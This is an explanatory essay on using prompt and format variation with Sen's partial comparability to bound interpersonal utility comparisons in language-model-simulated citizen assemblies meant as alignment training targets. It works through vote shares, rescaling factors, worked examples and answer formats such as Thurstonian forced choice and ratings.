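# Using prompt and format variation to set the limits of utility comparison in simulated citizen assemblies

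## Why a simulated assembly's average depends on unknown scales

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who study a public question, discuss it and arrive at a recommendation or decision. Organisers generally choose the members by lottery, so that the group resembles the population it comes from. In a simulated citizen assembly, a language model takes the place of the people. Researchers write short profiles of citizens, called personas, have the model answer a question as each citizen in turn, and combine the answers as if a sample of the public had given them.

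The idea comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue acceptable goals. A developer who wants a model to reflect the public's values can use an assembly's combined answers as a target utility, meaning the numbers or pairwise preferences over outcomes that the developer trains the model to match. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers decide on their models' values, credits an early form of the idea to a 2022 article by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who called it "simulated deliberative democracy". In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues went further by running an assembly and training a model on its votes. They had measured the preferences of existing models and disliked what they found. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They offered the assembly as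 a better source of values.

### The 2025 assembly, step by step

1. The researchers took 373 outcomes, each a short description of a state of the world. The paper's examples of outcomes run from the gift of a kayak to a national carbon tax. From the 69,378 possible pairs they sampled 12,746 and turned each pair into a question: which of these two do you prefer?

2. For every question they drew six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. To each profile they added a party, Democrat or Republican, with equal probability.

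3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, answered as each of the six citizens and cast one vote per citizen. Its instructions told it to take into account the biases and beliefs that fit the profile.

4. The researchers then computed the assembly's preference for outcome x over outcome y as a vote share, with K = 6:

   share for x over y = (number of personas voting for x) / K

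5. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of the questions, so that its probability of choosing x would match the share. They kept the other 2,550 questions for testing.

Fine-tuning raised the small model's agreement with the simulated assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of the test questions. The comparison includes no human answers. The training and test sets were also split by question rather than by outcome. Each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average, so most test questions probably pair two outcomes that also appeared in training.

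A persona's party does not depend on the rest of its profile, so a persona from Wyoming is as likely to be a Democrat as one from Vermont, and there are no independents. The instructions also treat the parties differently, telling the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats and not to assume moderate views for Republicans. The panel is also very small, with only six voters. If personas at large split evenly on a pair, a panel of six will still show a majority of at least four to two about 69% of the time.

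Later projects have improved on some of this, though mostly to predict votes. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) draws its simulated voters from the joint distribution of age, sex, region, education and marital status in the Korean census, and compares the results with certified election returns. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) starts from real survey respondents and can query the model several times for each one, but it keeps only the majority answer as that respondent's vote. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used profiles from a Korean public deliberation about two nuclear reactors, argues against ever substituting simulated participants for a public in policy decisions. No later study appears to have reused the *Utility Engineering* assembly as a training target, so the 2025 version remains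 the natural starting point.

### What a vote share leaves out

A vote share measures only how many personas prefer an outcome. A persona's intensity on a pair of outcomes is the difference between the utility numbers it attaches to them. Suppose four of six personas mildly prefer x to y, each with an intensity of 1, while the other two would be badly hurt by x and prefer y with an intensity of 5 each. The vote share for x is 4/6, and it would still be 4/6 if those two preferred y with an intensity of 500. Under the original intensities, y wins by 10 to 4 when they are summed.

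The vote share partly reflects how strongly personas prefer an option, because their votes are noisy. A nearly indifferent persona may vote for x on one run and y on the next, so over many personas these votes tend to cancel out. But once a persona votes the same way every time, a stronger preference can't change the share any further.

Training then adds its own distortion by turning breadth of support in the assembly into strength of preference in the trained model. Mazeika and colleagues use a statistical model of noisy choice to infer the size of a model's preference from how reliably it picks one outcome over another. If five of six personas vote for x and the model learns to choose x five times in six, this method will assign it a fairly strong preference for x, even if all five personas barely cared.

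*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a simple case for counting the intensity of preferences. If one person's refusal to wear a mask spares that person some inconvenience but gives another a severe illness, the preference against illness should weigh more. With three refusers and one vulnerable person, a head count would wrongly favour the refusers. The same paper warns that when most of the people labelling training data are insensitive to some form of discrimination, equal weighting will produce systems that cause harm. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which the paper sets out, provides a theoretical case. It assumes that each person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, so the size of each person's utilities affects the result.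 *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) builds a procedure on a similar intuition, that the more strongly a person feels about a pair of options, relative to some norm, the more say that person should have over it.

Political equality counts against weighting by intensity. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of democracy as collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". The paper does not discuss weighting by intensity, but one vote each meets its definition in the most obvious way, and a rule that gives more say to people who feel more strongly needs a defence. The usual defence is that a sum also treats people equally, because it counts a unit of gain or loss the same no matter whose it is.

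That reply is fair, but it assumes that a unit means the same thing for everyone. There is particular reason to doubt this with personas. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that synthetic respondents can flatten or misrepresent identity groups. If a model exaggerates how strongly rural Republicans feel about gun laws, for example, adding up intensities gives the exaggerated persona extra influence, whereas a head count would limit it to one vote. The measurement objection therefore looks more serious than the equality objection for a simulated assembly. But cases like the mask case are too common to ignore, so it makes sense to see how far intensity can be used without assuming we know the units.

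### Utility numbers and their units

Utility numbers carry different amounts of information depending on which changes to them leave their meaning intact. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, set out the standard definitions. Utility is *ordinal* if only the ranking means anything: the numbers 1, 2, 3 and the numbers 1, 2, 300 describe the same preferences. It is *cardinal* if the relative sizes of differences mean something as well. One may then replace a person's utility u only by

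v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0.

This is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It moves the zero point and changes the size of the unit, but a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large.

Cardinal utility only allows comparisons within one person, but a sum needs comparisons between people. The weakest assumption that makes a plain sum meaningful is *unit comparability*. In the terms of *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), everyone's transformation must share the same scaling factor a, while the constant b may differ between people. The constants cancel when one outcome's total is subtracted from another's. If the total for x is 4 units higher than the total for y, adding 100 to one person's utilities raises both totals by 100 and leaves the gap at 4. Unit comparability lets us compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of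 utility, so we can say that Ann gains more than Bob loses, but not that Ann is better off than Bob.

The scaling factors do not cancel. Take two personas and two outcomes, with illustrative numbers:

| | Carbon tax | No carbon tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Persona B | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| **Sum** | **6** | **5** | **+1** |
| Persona B, scale doubled | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| **Sum with B doubled** | **7** | **8** | **−1** |

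Doubling B's numbers is a positive affine transformation, so on the cardinal reading it changes nothing about B. B still prefers no tax, and the relative sizes of all B's differences stay the same. But the doubling changes the assembly's verdict from the tax to no tax. The tax wins if B's scaling factor is less than 1.5 times A's and loses if it is more. We can't tell from the personas' preferences whether the right ratio is above or below 1.5.

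Giving everyone equal weight does not solve this problem unless the utilities are already in a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote the game theorists Luce and Raiffa on the need for an "outside thing" that both persons can measure, to fix the relation between their units. Money plays that role in the special case where an extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility however much money that person already has. Caradonna and Raines generalise the idea and define utilities as comparable when a common unit of this kind exists. However, the same preferences may allow several common units, and different units will generally give different utilitarian rankings. Choosing between them requires further economic or moral considerations.

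### Wording and the size of the unit

A persona has no income or behaviour against which to check its numbers. It has only answers, and the strength of a model's answers varies with the wording of the question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tested language models with 50 differently worded prompts for comparing items such as numbers, names and cities. Prompts with words from "decisive" or "judgmental" domains drew stronger preferences than prompts with words from "aesthetic" or "psychological" domains. The study used no personas, so it shows only that wording can strengthen or weaken expressed preferences in general.

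In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues varied language, spelling, framing, option labels and surrounding text, and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each correlated highly across versions. This is good evidence that the pattern of a model's preferences is stable, but it cannot detect a change of unit, because the measure they used, Pearson correlation, stays the same under a positive affine transformation. If one wording produced exactly double the utilities of another, the correlation would still be 1.

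A change of unit can change rankings only if it differs between personas. If a blunter wording doubles every persona's utility differences, the sum doubles and no ranking changes. But if it doubles them only for personas with strong party loyalties, rankings can reverse, as in the table. The case for a more careful method depends on how often this happens with personas, which is an empirical question.

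The Pareto rule avoids this problem. It ranks one outcome above another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Multiplying a persona's utility differences by a positive number never changes their sign, so the choice of scales cannot change a Pareto ranking. But the rule seldom applies. In the 2025 assembly, with party assigned by a fair coin, 31 panels in 32 contain both Democrats and Republicans. On any question that divides the parties, the rule cannot rank the outcomes for those panels.

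Blackorby and Bossert review a variant of Arrow's impossibility theorem. It shows that no complete and transitive ranking can treat people impartially, favour an outcome when everyone gains from it, and stay the same whatever scale each person's utility is on. They conclude that comparisons between people must be allowed. The theorem applies only to rankings that decide every pair of outcomes, so it doesn't rule out a ranking that uses rough comparisons and decides fewer pairs.

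### Keeping all the scales

The proposed method puts the same outcomes to the same personas in every reasonable way, varying the wording, order, answer format, persona template and model settings. Each way of asking yields its own set of scales for the personas. The method keeps every set rather than picking one as correct, and adds up the personas' utilities under each. It reports that x is at least as good as y only when x's total is at least as high as y's under every set of scales. If the ranking changes from one set to another, it reports the pair as undecided. In the carbon tax example, the verdict for the tax would stand if B's factor ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 times A's across the ways of asking, but there would be no verdict if it ranged from 0.8 to 2 times A's.

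Sen (1970) set out the economic theory behind this in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*. He observed that earlier work had considered only full comparability of welfare between persons or none, and he developed the cases in between. Running the procedure on an assembly would require the same persona to answer many questions, so that its intensities could be measured on a connected set of outcomes. This would need a different design from the 2025 one, which drew new personas for each question.

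The limits also depend on what counts as a different way of asking. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) compared nine open-weight models on preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model influenced the results more than prompt wording did. An assembly that varied the wording but used a single model could make its verdicts look firmer than they are.

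As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the whole procedure. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) also uses many simulated respondents, but it fits a single set of weights to make their combined answers match a human population, whereas this proposal would keep many sets of scales. The nearest precedent is a footnote in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that mentions Sen's partial comparability as a possible way around the difficulty of comparing people's utilities but does not develop the idea.

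## Sen's method for partly comparable utilities

Sen's case for partial comparability starts from judgments that people already make. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, retell one of his examples. A society of two people, i and j, could be in state X or state Y. Person i is better off in X and person j is better off in Y, so the Pareto rule can't rank the two states. But if X is much better for i and only slightly worse for j, a planner could reasonably rank X first. If i's gain is about as large as j's loss, the planner may have no good way to rank them. A theory of comparison should allow a ranking in the first case without requiring one in the second.

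Full comparability, for which Sen cites the economist Alfred Marshall, requires a verdict in both cases, while noncomparability, for which he cites Lionel Robbins, allows a verdict in neither. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, adds that Robbins thought comparisons between people were "purely normative", with no "scientific content", but still gave normative analysis of this kind an important role in economics. Sen's method works the same way whether the comparisons come from measurement or from values, so it doesn't depend on whether Robbins was right.

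### From utility profiles to rescaling factors

Suppose that n personas each have a cardinal utility function, u₁ to uₙ, in whatever unit the questions happened to produce. An admissible profile is a list of utility functions, one per persona, that we are prepared to treat as having a common unit. It replaces each uᵢ with aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. Write dᵢ for uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y), the amount by which persona i prefers x to y, which is negative if the persona prefers y. Under an admissible profile, the total for x exceeds the total for y by

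D = a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + … + aₙ·dₙ.

The constants bᵢ cancel, as they do under unit comparability. The positive numbers aᵢ, the *rescaling factors*, remain, but only the ratios between them affect the sign of D. Multiplying every factor by ten makes D ten times larger without changing its sign. The sign therefore depends on one ratio when there are two personas and on 99 when there are a hundred.

The *comparability set* contains all the combinations of rescaling factors that we regard as admissible. The rule is:

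x is at least as good as y if D ≥ 0 for every combination in the comparability set.

A claim that passes this test is a *robust judgment*. If D is positive for some combinations and negative for others, x and y are an *undecided pair*.

Each member of the set is a combination of factors, one for each persona. Recording a separate range for each persona would lose information about which factors occur together. In the carbon tax example, persona A gains 3 from the tax and persona B loses 2. Suppose one way of asking gives both personas a factor of 1 and a blunter way gives both a factor of 2. The tax wins by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so the judgment is robust. If we recorded only that each persona's factor lies between 1 and 2, we would also have to allow a factor of 1 for A and 2 for B. The tax would then lose by 1, and the pair of options would become undecided.

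Pivato describes Sen's own model as a weighted sum of utilities in which the list of weights is an unknown member of a *convex cone*. The set is a cone because multiplying every weight in an admissible list by the same positive number gives another admissible list, and this rescaling changes no verdict. It is convex because any mixture of two admissible lists is also admissible.

Assuming convexity does not change this rule's verdicts, even though a mixture of two ways of asking need not match any real way of asking. D is a weighted sum of the factors, so if D is at least zero under two combinations, it is at least zero under every mixture of them. A researcher with ten measured combinations therefore gets the same verdicts as one who adds all their mixtures. In the carbon tax example, using only two values for B's factor, 0.8 and 1.3 times A's, gives the same result as using the whole range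 between them.

### The case of Nero

Pivato reports that Sen asked rhetorically whether Nero's gain in welfare when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. The Pareto rule doesn't settle this, because Nero gained while the others lost. Calculating an exact utilitarian sum would settle it, but that requires knowing how Nero's unit of utility compares with everyone else's.

Some illustrative numbers show how little of that knowledge is necessary. Suppose the fire gives Nero 50 units and costs each of 1,000 Romans 1 unit. Set each Roman's rescaling factor at 1 and call Nero's r. The outcome without the fire then beats the outcome with it by

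D = 1,000 − 50·r.

This is positive for every r below 20, so the fire is worse unless a unit of Nero's utility counts for at least 20 units of a Roman's. At exactly 20, the totals are equal. Someone who thinks r is between a tenth and ten can condemn the fire without narrowing that range.

The Romans needn't all have the same factor either. If their factors differ, the sum of those factors replaces the 1,000 in the formula, so only their average matters. If 900 Romans had factors near 0 and the other 100 had a factor of 1, the fire would still be worse as long as Nero's factor stayed below about 2.

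Nothing in the mathematics rules out a factor of 21. To use the rule to condemn the fire, we first need either an empirical claim, such as that human nervous systems are too alike for such a gap, or a moral one, such as that a fair procedure should never let one person count for that much.

### What follows from the rule

Pivato states that Sen's approach gives a ranking that is more complete than the Pareto ranking and less complete than the utilitarian one.

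The rule always produces a *partial ranking*, which Sen calls a quasi-ordering. Piggins and Salles define this as a relation that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). The ranking is reflexive because comparing x with itself makes every dᵢ zero. It is transitive because, for any combination of factors in the set, the difference between the totals for x and z is the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z. If x is robustly at least as good as y, and y is robustly at least as good as z, neither of those differences is negative for any combination. Their sum isn't either, so x is robustly at least as good as z.

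When nothing is comparable, the set contains every combination of positive factors, and the rule becomes the Pareto rule. If no persona prefers y to x, every dᵢ is zero or more, so D is also zero or more whatever the factors. If one persona prefers y, we can make that persona's factor so large that its loss outweighs everyone else's gains and D becomes negative. So x is robustly at least as good as y only when nobody prefers y. It is strictly better when, in addition, somebody prefers x.

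Under unit comparability we know all the ratios between the factors, so the set contains only one combination and its multiples. Because D has the same sign for all of these, the rule decides every pair.

Between these extremes, narrowing the set can decide more comparisons but cannot reverse any, because if D is at least zero throughout a set, it is at least zero throughout any part of it. At most, a strict preference becomes a tie. In the carbon tax example, if B's factor ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 times A's, the tax is strictly better overall, because its total is higher at every value except 1.5, where the totals are equal. If further evidence narrowed the set to exactly 1.5, the result would be a tie.

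The same fact gives researchers an incentive to test fewer wordings, which is the easiest way to get a fuller ranking, because leaving out a way of asking can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. A high number of decided pairs is therefore not a sign of quality by itself.

### Degrees of comparability

Sen's article sets out to develop "a continuum of intermediate assumptions" between no comparability and full comparability. He also covered the subject in *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings*, a chapter of his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1972) is a one-page correction to the 1970 article, and anyone who relies on the article's exact conditions should read it too.

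A simple continuum, which should not be mistaken for Sen's own measure of degree, is enough to show how the idea works. Suppose that no persona's factor is more than k times any other persona's, and that every combination within this limit is admissible. For a given pair, let G be the total gain of the personas who prefer x and L the total loss of those who prefer y, both in the units as measured. The worst case for x puts all the gainers at the lowest factor and all the losers at k times that factor. So x is robustly at least as good as y exactly when

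G ≥ k·L.

Each pair therefore has its own breaking point, the ratio of gains to losses. The table shows this ratio for three illustrative cases. The second is the earlier panel of six, in which four personas mildly preferred x and two strongly preferred y.

| Judgment | Total gains | Total losses | Holds up to k = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax at least as good as no tax | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| y at least as good as x, panel of six | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
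| No fire at least as good as fire | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

At k = 1, which is unit comparability, all three judgments hold. At k = 2 the carbon tax pair is undecided, and at k = 5 only the judgment about Nero still holds. Above k = 20 that pair is undecided too. As k grows without limit, only the judgments that the Pareto rule also makes remain.

Blackorby obtained similar results for a different procedure, which produces a nested sequence of partial rankings. For any two social states, he could characterise the least amount of interpersonal comparison needed to rank them. The last column of the table gives similar information for the simple continuum. The main difference is that Blackorby lets a person's relative importance vary over the set of social states, while Sen's rule applies a given combination of factors to every pair of outcomes.

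Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many questions of public policy, such as whether to transfer wealth from the very rich to the very poor, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. These cases fall near the bottom of the table, where gains are many times larger than losses. Questions that divide a citizens' assembly are probably more often near the top, since a proposal with such lopsided effects is less likely to need an assembly. How many pairs can still be ranked will depend on the outcomes as much as on the personas.

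A single number k also discards information about which personas' factors vary. Suppose 99 personas in an assembly have almost the same factor under every way of asking, while the last one's factor varies between 1 and 5. The bound k has to be about 5 to cover that one persona, so it allows every other persona's factor to vary as much. If the unstable persona is indifferent between two options, with gains of 3 and losses of 2 among the others, this bound leaves the pair undecided. The full comparability set would decide it, because the unstable persona contributes nothing to D.

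### Undecided pairs are not ties

"Undecided" does not mean "equally good". Piggins and Salles explain the difference with a device from the philosopher John Broome, who lines up alternatives from worst to best and compares each with a fixed standard. In his example, the alternatives are churches, from a plain chapel to St Peter's in Rome, and the standard is Stonehenge. The chapel is less impressive than Stonehenge, and St Peter's is more impressive. Broome thinks there is no determinate answer to whether some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral, are more impressive than Stonehenge.

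In a numerical version of Nero's fire, Nero still gains 50, each victim loses 1, and one unit of Nero's utility counts for at least half and at most four times as much as a Roman's. The chain consists of fires that hurt more and more Romans, and the standard is no fire. Under every admissible factor, the fire is never better than the standard if it has 200 or more victims, and never worse if it has 25 or fewer. From 26 to 199 victims, the comparison is undecided.

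Suppose 100 victims each lose 1 in one fire, while in a second fire each victim gets a little compensation and loses only 0.9. The victims' total loss falls from 100 to 90, so the comparison with no fire is still undecided in both cases. But the second fire is better than the first, because it is better for every victim and no worse for Nero. Undecided therefore cannot mean equally good, because both fires would then be as good as no fire, and so as good as each other.

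A verdict in favour of burning down the homes of 25 people for one man's pleasure will strike most readers as monstrous. Partial comparability addresses doubts about how to compare different people's units of utility, but it does not answer the objection that gains and losses should not be added up in the first place, for instance because the victims have rights.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe an undecided pair. On the traditional account, which Piggins and Salles trace through economics and philosophy, it is false that either option is better and false that they are equal. Ruth Chang and James Griffin argue that such options can still be comparable, by being "on a par" or "roughly equal". Piggins and Salles also describe a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz that fits Sen's rule closely. Given a collection of rankings, one option is at least as good as another if every ranking places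 it at least as high, and the two are on a par if one ranking places the first higher and another places the second higher. Each combination of rescaling factors gives one complete ranking, so every undecided pair under Sen's rule is on a par in Rabinowicz's sense.

Another objection is that the undecided zone has sharp edges. It seems odd that a fire with 199 victims is undecided and one with 200 is settled, when "better than" seems to have no exact boundary. The sharpness comes from treating four as an exact limit on Nero's factor. If that limit is rough, so is the boundary, and a verdict close to it deserves less trust. Reporting the breaking point next to each verdict would let readers see how close the verdict is to the boundary.

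### Why not average the factors?

Pivato describes the correct list of weights as unknown. Averaging over the possible lists would yield one set of factors and a complete ranking, but the result of an ordinary average depends on which persona we arbitrarily choose as the reference. Suppose that B's factor is half of A's under one way of asking and double A's under another. If we hold A's factor at 1, B's average is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so B counts for 25% more than A. If we hold B's factor at 1 instead, A's factor is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which also averages 1.25, so A counts for 25% more than B.

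A geometric mean avoids this, because the square root of 0.5 × 2 is 1 whichever persona comes first. *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995) finds that very few methods of distilling conflicting interpersonal comparisons into one set satisfy a mild list of requirements. If the comparisons are meaningful as ratios, the method must take a Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each quantity to a power and multiplies the results, as a geometric mean does. If they carry information only about levels and differences, the method must be dictatorial, meaning that one of the conflicting sets of comparisons always prevails.

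Persona utilities have no natural zero, so the second result looks like the closer fit to an assembly. Taking the geometric mean of the factors seems to avoid that result only by assuming that all the ways of asking agree about each persona's own preferences and differ only in their units. Even if that assumption holds, the mean depends on how many times each kind of wording appears. Three near-copies of one prompt will pull the mean towards that prompt, whereas duplicates don't affect Sen's rule.

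Sen's rule has the opposite weakness, because one odd wording can undo a verdict that fifty others support. For something as consequential as an AI model's training target, reaching too few verdicts seems better than reaching too many. But a single badly built prompt can undo many sound verdicts, so the prompts need to be chosen more carefully than if the results were averaged.

### Later work

Only a few researchers have built on Sen's model. Pivato lists elaborations by Fine (1975), Blackorby (1975) and Basu (1980), a critique by Bezembinder and Van Acker (1987), and a similar model by Baucells and Shapley (2006, 2008), which Pivato calls "convex cone utilitarianism". Pivato's own related papers combine approximate comparisons with ordinal preferences and with preferences over gambles. Piggins and Salles (2007) thought that the large literature on interpersonal comparisons had not really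 developed the model, and named only Blackorby and Basu as exceptions.

Sen also applied this method to comparisons within one person's life. Piggins and Salles describe his work on what people are able to do and be, such as being healthy or literate. It is often unclear how much literacy makes up for a given loss of health, so Sen proposed using a range of weights. A person's situation has definitely improved only if it improves under every weight in the range.

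The most recent extension instead varies how utilities are transformed before they are added. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) consider people who disagree about how much inequality matters, for example in climate policy or a pandemic. They require a partial ranking to satisfy four conditions: continuity, a strong form of the Pareto rule, approval of transfers from better-off to worse-off people, and separability, which roughly means that a choice doesn't depend on people it doesn't affect. They show that such a ranking corresponds to a set of evaluation functions. Each function applies an increasing, concave transformation to utilities and adds the results, so a gain counts for no more, and usually for less, when it goes to someone who is already well off.

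An example shows how this differs from Sen's rule. Outcome x gives two people utilities of 4 and 4, while y gives them 1 and 9. A plain sum ranks y higher, by 10 to 8. Adding square roots gives 4 for both outcomes, and adding logarithms ranks x higher. If the set contains both the plain sum and the logarithm, the two outcomes are left unranked.

But adding 100 to the first person's utility in both outcomes gives 104 and 4 for x, and 101 and 9 for y, and all three methods now prefer y. The added constant no longer cancels, because the effect of a concave transformation depends on how well off each person is to begin with. Miyagishima and Yoshida's criterion therefore needs comparable levels of utility as well as comparable units. An assembly whose personas' answers reveal only differences in utility can use Sen's rule but not theirs.

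### Where the admissible factors come from

According to Pivato, all of these models of social aggregation assume a given system of approximate comparisons, and he offers an account of where one might come from. His model describes a person by a physical state (health and wealth, for example) and a psychological state (beliefs, desires and emotions). Approximate comparison is an incomplete ranking of these combined states. It might rank a healthy, safe person above someone dying of haemorrhagic fever but leave two people in similar circumstances unranked.

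Pivato's main argument that people can make such comparisons is that they already compare their own psychological states. They do this when they remember being less happy in an old job or decide whether to undergo psychotherapy. They also have preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to be free of an addiction. If people can compare their past and possible future selves, Pivato argues, they can plausibly make similar comparisons with at least some other people.

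He then tries several ways to build a wider system of comparisons. He shows that one obvious strategy, which uses several criteria of well-being at once, fails. Another starts from people's feelings of envy or pity for one another. In a third, he assumes that each person can accurately compare only people with similar psychologies, and joins these local comparisons into a global system if they are consistent with each other.

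None of this transfers easily to a simulated assembly. A persona is a profile in a prompt, with no past self to remember or future to plan for. Researchers could ask a language model whether one persona would envy another, but its answer may also change with the wording. Pivato's model also starts from a ranking of states rather than cardinal utilities, although he develops a special case that represents approximate comparisons of utility.

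Sen's rule therefore requires the actual combinations of rescaling factors for a particular group of personas, which the theory doesn't provide. In an assembly, these have to come from the personas' answers. A vote, a rating out of ten and a stated sum of money each express strength of preference in a different unit, and a rescaling factor is meaningless until the units are clear.

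## How each answer format sets a unit of intensity

Researchers can measure how strongly a persona prefers one outcome to another in at least five ways. All of them produce numbers, but a difference of 1 means something different in each.

| Format | What the persona does | What serves as utility | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated forced choice | Picks one of two outcomes, many times over | A value that fits how often each outcome wins | The persona's own inconsistency |
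| Rating | Gives each outcome a number from 0 to 100 | The rating | A hundredth of the distance between the ends of the scale |
| Willingness to pay | Names the most it would pay to have one outcome instead of another | The sum of money, as a utility difference | A dollar |
| Point budget | Divides 100 points among proposals | The points | A hundredth of the persona's budget |
| Lottery choice | Chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble | The probability that makes the two equally attractive | The gap between the gamble's best and worst outcomes |

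### Repeated forced choice

A forced choice offers two outcomes and accepts only "A" or "B". A single answer shows which outcome the persona prefers but not by how much, so researchers repeat the question. In most of their experiments on existing models, Mazeika and colleagues sent each prompt ten times. They also presented the outcomes in both orders and averaged the results.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a type of model that goes back to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same law as the basis for its own forced-choice questions. The model treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity that takes a new value each time the question comes up:

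U(x) ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x)).

The mean μ(x) serves as the outcome's utility, and the variance σ²(x) measures how much the persona wavers about it. On each occasion the persona picks the outcome with the higher value. If the values for x and y are independent, their difference is also normally distributed, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). So

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

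where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Fitting the model means finding the means and variances that best match the observed choices across all pairs.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise. If we multiply every μ and every σ by ten, all the probabilities stay the same, so no number of answers can reveal the absolute size of either. The analyst has to fix the scale, for example by setting every σ to 1. Then

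μ(x) − μ(y) = √2 · Φ⁻¹(share of answers choosing x).

| Share choosing x | Utility difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 76% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 98% | 2.9 |
| 100% | No finite value |

Suppose persona A chooses a carbon tax 76% of the time and persona B chooses no tax 98% of the time. Under a Thurstonian model, B's opposition then counts nearly three times as much as A's support. B may care more, or B's profile may just contain a party label that settles the answer, while A's profile leaves the language model's answers more room to vary. The Thurstonian model can't distinguish these explanations because it infers the strength of a preference from how consistent the answers are.

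One could defend noise as a common unit by arguing that the smallest difference each person can notice should count equally. This is hard to apply to personas, because their noise depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If a model answers with a single letter, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of its choice. An 88% preference becomes a 73% preference, and the utility difference falls from about 1.7 to 0.9. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, but a change of unit doesn't affect correlation. For an assembly, differences in how consistently personas answer are a more serious problem than temperature, since raising it shrinks every persona's utility differences by about the same proportion.

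Unanimous answers cause a separate problem. If x gets 19 of 20 votes against y, the estimated difference is 2.3, but if it gets all 20, the estimate is infinite. Comparisons with other outcomes can help. If x beats m 76% of the time and m beats y 76% of the time, x is about 2 units above y even if x always beats y directly. But if a persona always prefers every outcome in one group to every outcome in another, no comparison can link the groups in this way. Fitting software will then return a large number that depends on when it stops or how it penalises extreme values. This seems likely to happen with partisan personas and partisan questions, and how much those personas count would then depend on a technical setting.

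Forced choice also hides cases where there is no clear preference to measure. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing an option. Depending on the model, they gave one of these two answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences. If a model that would have answered "depends" is forced to choose and picks the same outcome every time, the Thurstonian model will record an intense preference.

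Predicting choices accurately doesn't establish a unit of intensity. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities separately for seven models in four domains, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. This is strong evidence that the choices follow a consistent ranking. But the predicted choice is whichever outcome has the higher utility, so doubling all of a model's utilities wouldn't change the accuracy of the predictions.

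### Ratings and point budgets

A rating needs no statistical model, but it depends on what the persona takes the ends of the scale to mean. Suppose one persona rates a carbon tax at 60 and no tax at 40, while another rates the tax at 0 and no tax at 100. The differences are 20 and 100, so five supporters like the first balance one opponent like the second. This weighting is correct only if the opponent cares five times as much as each supporter, and the supporters may just be avoiding extreme numbers.

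*Range normalisation* is one possible repair. It stretches each persona's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

v(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u).

The two personas now have differences of +1 and −1, which cancel out. But a persona that kept its scores between 40 and 60 because it barely cared gets the same boost as one that was merely cautious with numbers.

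The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add one that nobody is proposing, such as an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth (one of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*), and both personas rate it 0. The first persona's range grows from 20 to 60, so its difference on the tax shrinks from 1 to 1/3, and its influence on the tax decision shrinks with it. The second persona had already rated the tax 0, so its difference stays at 1.

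Equal steps on a rating scale may not be equal steps in utility. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) argues that earlier work on human life satisfaction confused ratings with utilities. It cites a study in which people said how much lifetime they would trade for a better state. The resulting utility curve was mildly concave, so a step near the bottom of the scale was worth more than a step near the top. If personas' ratings are curved in this way, no single rescaling factor can correct them.

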